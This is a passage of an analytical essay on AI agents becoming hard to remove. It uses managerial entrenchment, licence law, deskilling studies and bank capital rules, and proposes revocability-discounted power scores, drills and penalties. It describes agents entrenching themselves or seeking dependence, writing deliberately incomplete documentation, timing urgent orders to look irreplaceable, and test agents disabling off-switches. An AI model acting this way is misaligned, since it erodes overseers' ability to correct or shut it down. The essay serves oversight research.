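- V is the company's value before it pays the manager.
- G is the profit under this manager minus the profit under the best alternative, ignoring money already spent.
- f(G) is what the manager can extract in pay, perks and freedom to run pet projects. It rises with G, but by less than a dollar for each extra dollar.

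If the chief executive owns 1% of the railway and can bargain for a tenth of any increase in G, the upgrade costs them $10,000 in share value and brings them about $297,000. Managers with small stakes therefore invest well beyond what is best for the company. The board dismisses a manager only when G falls below a negative threshold, which is lower for more lenient boards.

An investment has to be hard to reverse to make a manager harder to remove. Hiring loyal workers does little, because a successor can fire them. Building a specialised plant that could be sold only at a large loss works much better.

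Shleifer and Vishny think their model fits the evidence that managers often overpay for acquisitions. But they admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers make these investments because they enjoy them.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Much of this applies to an AI agent even if it has no interest in keeping its job. The purchasing agent also spends its principal's resources. G rises whenever the agent stores supplier records in a format that only it can use, or builds a process around its own way of working. The company can't recover that effort, and its managers may realise they now depend more on the agent without knowing whether the work was worthwhile.

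The bargaining part of the model fits less well, because an agent draws no salary and owns no shares, so θ has no obvious counterpart. But pay in the model includes freedom of action, and an agent could get more of that. If managers tolerate conduct they would once have stopped, w has fallen, whether or not the agent intended it.

A bigger difference is that software can be copied. A railway can't copy its chief executive, but a company may be able to start a second copy of its agent with the same files and new credentials. The copy could use whatever the first one had built, so G would be close to zero. But if the model itself is at fault, a copy won't help, and the relevant G is the gap between the agent and a different system.

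Some of Shleifer and Vishny's remedies also carry over to AI agents. Head offices often give each division a fixed investment budget, even when the company has plenty of cash. This slows projects that entrench managers, but it also means losing some good projects. A company could similarly limit how much an agent may build before someone reviews it. Generous severance pay, which makes managers less desperate to protect their jobs, has no clear equivalent for software.

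### Permission that becomes permanent through reliance

The law sometimes prevents a permission from being withdrawn after the person who has it has made investments that depend on it. In property law, a licence is permission to use someone else's land, and the owner can normally end it at will. The Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Holbrook v. Taylor* (1976) concerned a rough road across the Holbrooks' land, which they had let a coal mine use from 1944. In 1965 the Taylors built a $25,000 house next door and used the road to bring in workers and materials, with the Holbrooks' consent or at least their tacit approval. The Taylors also spent about $100 widening the road, putting in a drain and spreading cinders.

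The two families fell out in 1970, and the Holbrooks stretched a steel cable across the road. The court held that the Holbrooks could no longer revoke the permission because the Taylors had built their home in reliance on it and had no other reasonable route to the house. The court quoted an earlier case, under which such a licence lasts as long as its nature requires.

The court acknowledged that many other courts disagree and hold that anyone who spends money relying on a licence takes a risk. Even where courts accept the doctrine, it has limits. In *Shoen v. Zacarias* (2019), a Californian case summarised by Justia, one neighbour had improved a patch of land by mistake and then kept using it with permission. The appeal court reversed a ruling that the permission was irrevocable, because the trial judge had set too low a bar for substantial spending and had applied the wrong legal standard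 when making the permission permanent.

The doctrine is about land, and an AI agent can't hold a licence in its own name. It would be a stretch to predict that a court would stop a company from switching off its purchasing agent because a supplier had rebuilt its warehouse around the agent's orders. But the case is a clear example of entrenchment. The Taylors' right of way covered the same strip of land before and after they built the house, and almost all the relevant spending was elsewhere, so an inspection of the road alone would have found only $100 of improvements.

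It also mattered that the Holbrooks asked for a written agreement about the road only in 1970, five years after the Taylors had built their house. A company that wants to stay free to withdraw an agent should probably tell suppliers and customers so before they start to rely on the agent.

### Memory and lost skills

Sourbut's post *Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that make an AI system hard to switch off. The system may gain power quickly, or without people noticing its power or its aims. It may have no single point of failure, defend itself, or spread, and other things that people value may depend on it. In the delay model, speed and concealment lengthen T, redundancy and spreading lower q, and self-defence could lower q or w. Dependence mostly lowers w and is unlikely to show up in a count of holdings.

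People can come to depend on an agent because of what it has learned about them. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory of power to AI systems that keep a full history of their dealings with a user. They argue that as people rely on the system to remember their commitments and preferences, they become less able to manage without it, and that changing provider means starting again without that history. They expect this to matter most when one system covers many parts of a person's life and the person can't take the history elsewhere. They offer these as propositions for others to test and report no measurements.

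How hard the purchasing agent is to remove depends largely on where its memory is stored. It may have learned that one supplier is always late in December and that another gives a discount if asked twice. A replacement can read these notes the same day if they are in ordinary files on the company's server, but if they are in a vendor's private database, the company may have to learn it all again.

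People can also lose the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the tool, some in the three months before it was introduced and some in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

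The study compared results before and after without random assignment, so a different mix of patients or seasonal variation could explain some of the drop. In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job. They said this would be harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommended regular practice with the tool switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

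A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used a similar tool. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
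|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using the tool. The experienced doctors showed no measurable improvement, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

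The Polish study also tested doctors who were still using the tool for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the Norwegian result is the better guide to the months after an emergency revocation, and the Polish result is the better guide to the first days, which a manager has to worry about when deciding whether to cut off a misbehaving agent today.

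Neither study tests what happens to people who never learn the skill. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automating junior work removes the practice that makes people experts, so fewer people can later check the machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that firms and individuals may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even if AI can't do it yet. A company that stopped training buyers five years ago can't regain the skill with a few weeks of practice.

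### Less checking, more attachment and more people who rely on the agent

A company can have a sensible financial reason to check an agent's work less. Suppose it costs the company $400 a day to have someone check the purchasing agent's orders, and this catches one $2,000 mistake every ten days. The checks save $200 a day, which is less than they cost, so the company stops them. A year later, nobody there knows what a fair price looks like. Misbehaviour would take longer to notice, which lengthens T, and taking the work back would cost more, which lowers w, but the company included neither effect when it compared the cost of the checks with the savings.

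Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to model how such choices add up across many people. Each person may do better by delegating more and checking less, but if everyone does this, shared standards of accuracy decline and everyone is worse off. Hila calls this result sociotechnical lock-in and argues that firm institutional rules and communication between users can prevent it. The model's equilibria aren't permanent, because users who meet too many errors change their behaviour. The model is theoretical and uses no field data, so it shows how lock-in could happen but not how common it is.

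An agent can also become harder to remove because people grow attached to it. Sourbut expects resistance to switching AI systems off to come perhaps as much from emotional dependence, and from what he regards as misplaced concern for the systems' welfare, as from economic dependence. The protests that brought back GPT-4o give some support to his point about emotional dependence. Staff are unlikely to grow attached to a purchasing agent, but they might to an agent they have talked to every day for years.

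People outside the organisation can come to rely on an agent too. Sourbut compares this to institutions that are "too big to fail", and points out that a shutdown would damage things somebody values, which gives that person a reason to resist it. Suppose that each of the company's 40 suppliers has connected its stock system to the purchasing agent and would lose $50,000 if the agent were removed. Their combined loss of $2 million isn't part of the company's revocation cost, but some of it could become part of that cost if the suppliers threatened to raise prices or stop giving credit.

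Shleifer and Vishny describe a deliberate version of this, in which managers can prefer unwritten understandings backed by their own reputation to formal contracts that would stay with the company after they left. Their example is the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. If the purchasing agent's arrangements with suppliers are informal and exist only in its correspondence, they may end when the agent is removed, while written contracts in the company's name would remain in force.

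### Dependence that people create and dependence that an agent seeks

An agent can become harder to remove by any of these routes without trying to. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies, in which humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually improves, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. Companies that keep close human oversight would lose business to those that hand over more decisions, and AI labour can grow much faster than the supply of trained people. In their view, economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human workers, and this protection weakens as that need declines.

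That claim is much broader than the claim that one company may hesitate to cancel one agent, and it rests on argument and historical comparison rather than measurement. The narrower claim has better support. The Polish colonoscopy study at least suggests that skills can weaken within months, and the Pentagon, whose own decisions had made it dependent on Claude, took months to replace it. Neither case required the AI system to try to make itself hard to remove.

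There is much less evidence that AI agents seek to be needed. Shleifer and Vishny's model gives a reason to expect this of any decision-maker that benefits from staying in place and controls someone else's resources, but it explains the behaviour of human managers. Sourbut sorts the six properties by who has a reason to create them. Developers want their systems to be robust, fast-growing and widely depended on, at least while they compete for customers. They have more mixed reasons to want systems that hide, defend themselves or spread, so he thinks those properties are more likely to come later, from AI systems that understand their own situation. On this view, dependence comes mostly from companies building it on purpose, for commercial reasons.

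In some controlled tests, models have interfered with their shutdown mechanisms. This mainly concerns q, and an agent that made people reluctant to use a working off switch would not need to interfere with the switch. Tests for unnecessary permissions, such as SysAdmin, would also miss such an agent. A more relevant experiment would offer an agent two equally good ways of doing a job, one that leaves clear records for a successor and one that only the agent could continue. If it chose the second more often after learning that the company was considering a replacement, that would be evidence of deliberate entrenchment.

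The cause of the dependence does not affect D today, since a w of 0.5 has the same effect however it arose, but it does affect what the company should expect next. Training, documentation and practice tend to reduce dependence that grows through neglect. An agent that was seeking dependence might work around those measures, for instance by writing documentation that looked complete but omitted something important.

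### Agents that make switching cheaper

Capable agents could also make each other easier to replace. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies keep old payroll, banking and customer systems largely because switching is tedious: someone has to move years of records, update recurring payments and notify everyone concerned. These tasks have clear tests of success, so AI agents can increasingly do them, running the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. As this work gets cheaper, they expect the cost of switching to approach zero.

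If they are right, the difficulty of switching that keeps today's software in place will not protect future agents from being replaced. The company could ask a second agent to read the first one's files, rebuild its connections to 40 suppliers and test them over a weekend. Agents also make it easier to use several services at once, so a company might keep two purchasing agents running and avoid an all-or-nothing switch.

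This is a forecast from an economic model, but it seems plausible for routine migration. Catalini and colleagues accept that some obstacles would remain, including other people's refusal to move and context that the company can't export, such as a private history of interactions that has made a system better at its job. They also expect switching to stay difficult where mistakes are very expensive to check for or correct, as in tax filings and regulated records. The Pentagon's strict security reviews of replacement models are an obstacle of this kind, and faster software would not remove them.

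A company that automates the migration also has to choose which agent does it. An agent that manages its own replacement controls what its successor learns. A different agent avoids that conflict of interest but may share the first one's faults, which is why Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. If people check the migration instead, the company needs expertise that it may have let go.

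### Telling useful agents from entrenched ones

It might seem that a score which rises with removal cost simply penalises good agents, because every useful agent is costly to lose. This would be true if an assessor compared having the agent with having nothing. But if another agent could take over tonight and do equally good work, removing the present one would cost the company nothing, however valuable the work was. So the comparison should be with the best replacement. It then helps to split the revocation cost, C, into two parts:

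C = friction + lost service

Friction is the one-time cost of changing over. The earlier figure of $2 million for C was all friction, because in that example the replacement, once working, was just as good as the present agent. Lost service is the value the company loses after the changeover if the replacement does the job worse, added up over the period the managers consider. Suppose the best replacement would save the company $1,000 a day less than the present agent, and the managers look ahead 300 days. The lost service is then $300,000, which raises C to $2.3 million.

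The table applies this to the earlier list of ten equally likely kinds of misbehaviour, with the same decision rule, q, delay and r.

| Situation | Friction | Lost service | w | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is slow, replacement slightly worse | $2 million | $300,000 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Switching is free, replacement slightly worse | 0 | $300,000 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Switching is free, replacement much worse | 0 | $3 million | 0.2 | 0.80 |
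| Switching is free, replacement equally good | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The company's need for its purchases and the agent's holdings are the same in every row. In the last row, the agent may be extremely useful, but nothing stops the company from removing it.

Free switching lowers D from 0.70 to 0.41, but the company would still tolerate four of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. In the third row, the replacement would save $10,000 a day less than the agent, perhaps because the agent has had longer to adapt to the company. D is higher there than in the first row, even though switching costs nothing. Shleifer and Vishny's model has no friction, since a new manager can take over immediately for free. Managers in the model entrench themselves only by widening the gap in performance, G. Agents could therefore become harder to remove even if Catalini and colleagues are right about migration.

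The gap can widen from $1,000 to $10,000 a day because the agent has become $9,000 a day better, or because the best replacement has become $9,000 a day worse, for example after the experienced buyers who would have taken over have left. D is 0.80 in both cases, and an assessor should report it either way, because the agent is equally hard to remove. In the first case, the company has gained something in return for its weaker position, though Shleifer and Vishny note that a board may sensibly refuse even a profitable investment if it gives a manager too much bargaining power. In the second, the company is no better off, and it could lower D again by rebuilding its fallback without making the agent less useful.

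## Ways to put the discount into a power score

An assessor who has estimated D still has to decide how to use it in a score. Nobody has settled this for AI agents, but bank regulators have worked for two decades on the similar question of how much to count credit that a bank has promised but can still cancel.

### How banks count credit they can cancel

Suppose a bank has agreed to lend a customer up to $1 million, and the customer has borrowed $200,000. The customer may draw the other $800,000 later, so the bank must hold some capital against it. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, the bank multiplies the undrawn amount by a conversion factor. The factor is 40% for most commitments and 10% for those the bank can cancel at any time without notice. The bank would count $320,000 in the first case and $80,000 in the second.

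Like the bank, a company that gives its purchasing agent a payment token is exposed to whatever the agent may still spend. The conversion factor plays the same role as D. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes detailed rules for banks in the EU, and its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the allocation of off-balance sheet items* (2025) explain that the percentages assume the borrower has defaulted. This is why a guarantee of someone else's debt can count at 100% even when default is unlikely. D likewise assumes that the agent has started to misbehave.

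The parallel isn't exact, because a conversion factor estimates what the bank may lose, while a power score estimates what the agent can achieve. For example, if the company pays a fee to escape a contract, it loses money but the agent gains nothing.

Cancellable credit lines had a weight of zero under the 2006 version of the rules. According to the EBA, the Basel Committee later decided this was wrong, because consumer protection laws, weak risk management and worries about reputation can all keep a bank from cancelling. It proposed 10%, then concluded from banks' data that the right figure was higher, and considered keeping the low rate only for retail lending such as credit cards. The final standard applies 10% to all cancellable lines, with instructions for national supervisors to consider a higher rate where banks can't easily cancel in practice. This is good evidence that a right to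 cancel protects lenders less than it appears to. The 10% figure is a compromise among regulators, and an assessor can learn little from it about the right D for an AI agent.

The EBA's final draft of August 2025 lists four factors that may hinder cancellation:

- deficiencies in risk management, including monitoring and IT systems, that keep the bank from cancelling in time;
- commercial reasons for sparing the client or the relationship, when the bank's own credit assessment should have led it to cancel;
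- the risk that other market participants would think badly of the bank for cancelling;
- the risk of a lawsuit from a borrower who would lose opportunities, or investments made in order to benefit from the credit.

If a bank identifies any one of these as a constraint, it must choose the percentage as if it had no right to cancel, which raises the figure for an ordinary credit line from 10% to 40%. The first factor corresponds to the delay and reliability of revocation, and the other three mostly to willingness. The fourth also resembles the case of the Taylors, who built a house in reliance on the Holbrooks' permission.

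AFME (2024), a trade association for banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, objected to an earlier draft. It argued that no bank could prove that the factors were absent, since there is always some reputational or litigation risk. It also argued that the 10% figure already allowed for these risks, so raising it to 40% would count them twice. The EBA accepted the first point in part, and a bank now has to ignore its right to cancel only if it identifies one of the factors. The EBA rejected the second point because 10% had proved too low.

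AFME was right that a rule nobody can satisfy is useless. But under the EBA's solution, a bank that doesn't look hard for constraints will keep the lower percentage. The EBA limits this problem somewhat by requiring banks to consider evidence from their own experience.

The 10% figure is also taking effect slowly. According to *Implementing Basel 3 final (EU, UK and US)* (June 2026), a comparison by the law firm Clifford Chance, the EU's new rules have applied since January 2025, but cancellable lines still count for 0% until the end of 2029. The figure then rises in steps to 10% in 2033. The UK moves to 10% on 1 January 2027. As of June 2026, US regulators had published only a proposal with no start date. The EBA's four factors did not yet apply in July 2026, according to its web page for the *Regulatory Technical Standards on the allocation of off-balance sheet items*.

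The regulators also differ on what to count. The US proposal would include arrangements under which the bank has no obligation to lend. The EU exempts some arrangements in which the bank decides on each drawdown, provided, among other conditions, that it assesses the client's creditworthiness immediately beforehand. An assessor must likewise decide whether to count an agent's ability to make payments when a person has to approve each one. The EU's condition suggests a sensible answer, which is to exclude that ability from the score only if the person actually checks each payment.

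### Five scoring rules applied to the same holdings

Five rules for AI agents seem worth comparing:

- **No discount.** Every holding counts at face value.
- **Full formula.** Each holding counts at its face value multiplied by the estimated D.
- **Discount with a floor.** The assessor uses the formula but never counts a holding for less than a set share of its face value, here 10%.
- **Tested revocation only.** A holding counts in full unless recent tests have shown that the company can withdraw it.
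- **Separate figures.** The assessor reports holdings, delay, reliability and revocation cost side by side and does not combine them.

Current scores for agents mostly follow the first rule. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions on the paper's list scores 31, however easily its principal could withdraw them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) comes closer, with a weight of 2.5 for tools that make reversible changes and 5 for tools that make irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. But these weights depend on whether someone can undo the action, so the right to send wire transfers gets a 5 whether the company could withdraw it in a second or in a month.

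To compare the rules, suppose the company limits the $50,000 token to $500 an hour, needs two hours to cut it off, and has a q of 0.99. At first, removing the agent would cost $5,000, and the company would always do it. Later the buyers leave and the cost rises to $600,000. The company would then revoke access in only half the cases on the earlier list of ten kinds of misbehaviour.

The wallet contains ether, and a copy of its only key is outside the company's control. The company can exit the supply contract at a day's notice for $10,000, and its managers would do so with probability 0.7. Revoking the token has worked in 100 drills, but after the buyers leave, nobody checks whether the company could still manage without the agent.

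| Rule | Token at first | Token after the buyers leave | Contract | Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Full formula | $1,490 | $25,745 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Floor of 10% | $5,000 | $25,745 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Tested revocation only | $2,470 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

With no discount, all the holdings tie. The full formula ranks the token well below the contract at first and well above it after the buyers leave, even though nothing about the token changed. Under the testing rule, the contract ties with the wallet because the company has never tried to use the exit. The testing rule also gives the token a higher initial figure than the full formula does, because 100 successful drills are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

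The floor doesn't change how these holdings rank, but it can change the ranking when an agent has many small ones. Twenty tokens like the first would count as $29,800 under the full formula, less than one wallet, but as $100,000 with the floor, the same as two wallets. EU and UK regulators also use a floor. Clifford Chance reports that where banks may still estimate their own conversion factors, the estimates are subject to a floor based on half the standard figure.

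A floor on D can also overstate an agent's power. *Recursive Governance* warns that when a score adds up tool weights, a harmless program with dozens of read-only connections can be placed in the highest risk class. Fifty read-only tools weighted at 0.5 each would count as much as five tools for irreversible transfers. The floor should therefore apply to a face value that already reflects how much each holding lets the agent do.

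The testing rule has a precedent in banking. In a 2024 guide that the EBA quotes, the European Central Bank expects banks that use their own models to be able to show that they can detect a borrower's decline and act on it if they want to count certain cancellable lines at 0%. They are expected to show this with evidence that, in the previous year, very few borrowers of that type owed more at default than they had drawn at an earlier reference date. This puts the burden of proof on the party that benefits from the low figure, which the EBA's four factors no longer do.

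The fifth rule produces a table of its own:

| Holding | Face value | Delay | Reliability | Cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token at first | $50,000 | 2 hours | 0.99 | $5,000 |
| Token after the buyers leave | $50,000 | 2 hours | 0.99 | $600,000 |
| Contract | $50,000 | 1 day | 1 | $10,000 |
| Wallet | $50,000 | No limit | 0 | No way to withdraw it |

The wallet is still clearly the worst. The later token is faster to withdraw than the contract but far more expensive, so an assessor can't rank the two without deciding how to trade speed against cost. The table shows why the token became more worrying, which a rise from $1,490 to $25,745 would not. Its drawback is that a training penalty and a cap on an agent's total power each need a single number.

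The choice of rule will matter a lot in practice. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed inventory of what agents have authority to do, scored agents with two different formulas. The rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.73), but the formulas gave an agent the same one of five labels only 46% of the time. A company that refused every agent above a certain label would make quite different decisions depending on the formula.

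The testing rule with a floor seems the safest choice for enforcing a cap, because errors in an untested estimate then can't lower the score. The separate figures should go with it so that people can see what has changed. The full formula is better for planning, such as working out whether a company would gain more from faster revocation or from training a few buyers.

### Drills and trial periods

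A revocation drill should start timing at the unwanted behaviour, as T does. For example, the agent's account could place a harmless order that breaks the rules, at a random hour and without telling the staff who are supposed to notice. The company then times each part of the delay until the last service rejects a test request. Any test job that still takes effect after that counts as a failure.

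Showing that revocation is very reliable takes many drills. If 30 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a q of 0.99 takes about 300 straight successes, and 0.999 takes about 3,000. Software can run hundreds of drills on the last two stages, which are issuing the revocation and letting it spread. Noticing and deciding involve people, so the company will have far fewer results for those stages and should use cautious estimates.

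A company also learns little from drills about whether its managers would be willing to revoke access for real, because a manager who knows that the agent will be back in an hour gives up almost nothing by cutting it off. To learn what it would lose in a real revocation, the company has to go without the agent for a while.

Suppose the company does this every January. In the first year, its buyers take over within half a day, and the revocation cost is $100,000, as in the earlier example. In the second year, the buyers manage only a fifth of the usual orders on the first day, and the company estimates that full recovery would take 12 days, which raises the cost to $2 million. The higher cost lowers w from 0.7 to 0.3, even if every drill went perfectly in both years.

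A short trial can understate how much a company depends on an agent. A company with two days of stock could get through a one-day trial easily and still be in serious trouble after a week. An agent that knew the date could leave urgent orders for that day, which would make it look harder to replace. If even a short interruption would be dangerous, the company could give people a tenth of the work instead, although this won't show whether they could handle all of it. Regular trials also give the buyers practice, which should make it easier for them to take over next time.

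The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to prepare for something similar, with exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*, the strategies must allow for the supplier's failure, worsening quality and the end of the contract. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) adds that firms must be able to leave without disrupting their business or harming the service their clients receive. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to remove the service and its data. Their exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically".

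The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) requires a documented and regularly tested exit plan for each contract. Separate rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) cover tests of whether a firm could keep its critical functions going during a disruption. Those tests must include severe but plausible scenarios and, where appropriate, outside suppliers' services.

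A bank that runs an important function on a supplier's AI agent may therefore already have to produce much of the evidence for C. DORA is less helpful on T, because an orderly exit from a supplier can take months, while the bank may have to stop a misbehaving agent within minutes, before the replacement is ready. A good exit plan makes managers more willing to revoke access, but the bank still needs drills to learn how fast it can do so.

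### Penalising an agent for becoming harder to remove

A score can also influence how an agent behaves if training penalises the agent for raising it. Attainable utility preservation, the penalty on large changes in what an agent could achieve, is a natural starting point. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the ordinary reward R with:

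R − λ × Σ |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)| / scale

Here Q is how well the agent could do on one auxiliary goal after each option, and Σ adds the differences over all the goals. The scale keeps the penalty comparable across situations, and λ sets its weight. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. If only losses counted, avoiding shutdown would not be penalized.

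They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal, but an off-switch would end the episode after two steps unless the agent disabled it. The best outcome was to leave the switch alone and fail the task, which the full version did. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch. A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled it, unless its penalty was so heavy that it would have kept the agent from finishing ordinary tasks too.

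The short-sighted version failed because an agent that did nothing for one step could still disable the switch on the next. With the paper's settings, the penalty for disabling it was about 1 on a goal of staying switched on, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would have given 250.

The choice of baseline also mattered. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interfered with a pallet that was already moving. With a world in which it had never acted as the baseline, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

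A similar penalty could target the revocation cost, C:

penalty = k × (C after the action − C after the baseline action), or zero if C falls

Suppose the purchasing agent can store supplier records in the company's shared format, which takes $200 of extra work, or in a private format that would add $30,000 to the cost of replacing the agent. With k at 0.05, the private format carries a $1,500 penalty, so the agent does better to use the shared one. Unlike Turner and colleagues' penalty, this one should ignore decreases in C, because otherwise it would discourage the agent from writing instructions for a successor. It should also exclude increases in C that come from the agent doing better work, since the agent could otherwise avoid the penalty by being less useful.

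Each choice of baseline for C has a problem. If the company used C on the agent's first day, it would penalise the agent when buyers resigned for reasons of their own. If it used C in a world where the agent had never acted, the agent might delete a useful database to bring C back down. Comparing each action with an alternative at that moment seems best, but it handles slow changes badly. Suppose 10,000 orders over a year leave the buyers out of practice and add $500,000 to C. Each order adds only $50, and no company can estimate its revocation cost that precisely. Annual trials would detect the total, but too late for the agent to learn which actions had caused it.

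A cap on C has a related problem if switching costs fall generally, as Catalini and colleagues expect. Suppose better migration tools cut C from $2 million to $500,000, and the agent then adds $300,000 by using private formats. C is now $800,000, so a company that compared it only with the original $2 million would miss the agent's increase. The company has to recalculate the baseline with current tools.

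Existing proposals for keeping off-switches usable don't fill this gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority. The second is not to change the probability that the off-switch works, and the fourth is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents with incomplete information. But an agent that made its removal disastrous for people without touching the switch would still satisfy the second goal. Nayebi's result on human benefit assumes that people switch the agent off whenever that gives the better expected outcome. If the expected outcome includes the harm caused by switching off, people still meet that assumption when they keep a harmful agent because losing it would be worse.

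Nobody seems to have tested a penalty on removal cost. Turner and colleagues' evidence comes from toy environments with episodes of at most 20 steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends their approach to language-model agents by using overseers' scores and adjusting the penalty after each observed failure. Those adjustments would probably come too late to prevent entrenchment, which may cause no visible loss until someone tries to remove the agent. The five scoring rules are also untested. A useful study would score many deployed agents, follow them for a year, and check which rule best predicted the losses when something went wrong.

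### Objections to discounting at all

A lower score may lead a company to grant more access. Suppose the company caps its agent's discounted power at $50,000. The full formula counts each token as $1,490, so the agent could hold 33 of them, with a combined face value of $1.65 million. If q turned out to be 0.90 instead of 0.99, the expected exposure would be about $195,000, almost four times the cap. This is a serious objection to using the full formula for caps. With a 10% floor, the agent could hold only ten tokens, and the same error would raise the exposure to $59,000. Some limits should also stay in place whatever the score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that risk scores account for when delegated access expires, but never replace fixed rules, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without approval.

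A company or vendor might also add revocability mainly to lower a score. AFME raised a similar possibility for banks when it asked whether the EBA's classification would apply to single transactions, where lawyers could design contracts to reach a lower percentage. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model why visible compliance can coexist with little real protection. In their model, an AI vendor decides how easy its system is to audit and how much harm to prevent, and then a customer decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is useful only if the customer can act on the findings, and a switching cost of s divides the customer's recourse by 1 + s.

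In their worked example, the probability of harm would be 0.6 if the vendor did nothing to prevent it. With s at 9, the customer has a tenth of its original recourse and hardly monitors, and the probability of harm is 0.37. Lowering s to 1 reduces it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. In all three cases, the vendor exactly meets the minimum standard for auditability. The numbers are illustrative, but they support requiring outsiders to run or witness the drills and trials, so that a cancel option that is impractical to use earns no discount.

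Some harm is complete before anyone can react. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. Correcting the reward immediately afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. The discount therefore can't be based only on how fast a company can cancel access. A proper D already accounts for this kind of harm, because it stays near 1 for anything the agent can use up before the company reacts. Assessors who use a score like the one in *Recursive Governance* can keep its higher weight for irreversible actions and also apply D, as long as D reflects only how much the agent could do before losing access.

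The discount may also be wrong for many holdings at once. If 20 tokens depend on one switch with a 1% failure rate, the expected exposure is $29,800, but there is a 1% chance of losing up to $1 million. Bank rules address this kind of risk with lending limits. Conversion factors reduce the capital a bank must hold, but according to Clifford Chance, they don't apply to the limits on how much it may lend to a single borrower. A company could similarly cap the undiscounted total of holdings that depend on the same switch. The EBA also allows a bank to assess risk-management failings for the whole institution, so many credit lines could lose their low percentage because of one faulty IT system. Likewise, if a switch fails a drill, every grant that relies on it should lose its low percentage.

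Finally, a discount lowers the agent's power score but doesn't record who can withdraw its access. An administrator who can cancel the tokens of 200 agents could stop a company's purchases, or threaten to. Nayebi proves in a simple game that an agent can be fully correctable and still make people worse off on average, and that a beneficial agent need not be correctable. A low D therefore shows only that somebody can stop the agent, and an assessor should list who can do so and how they could use that power. The company could let any one of several people suspend an agent but require two to restore or widen its access. A single careless or hostile employee could still halt deliveries under that rule. Requiring two people for every suspension would prevent this but lengthen T, as Tether's need for several approvals does.
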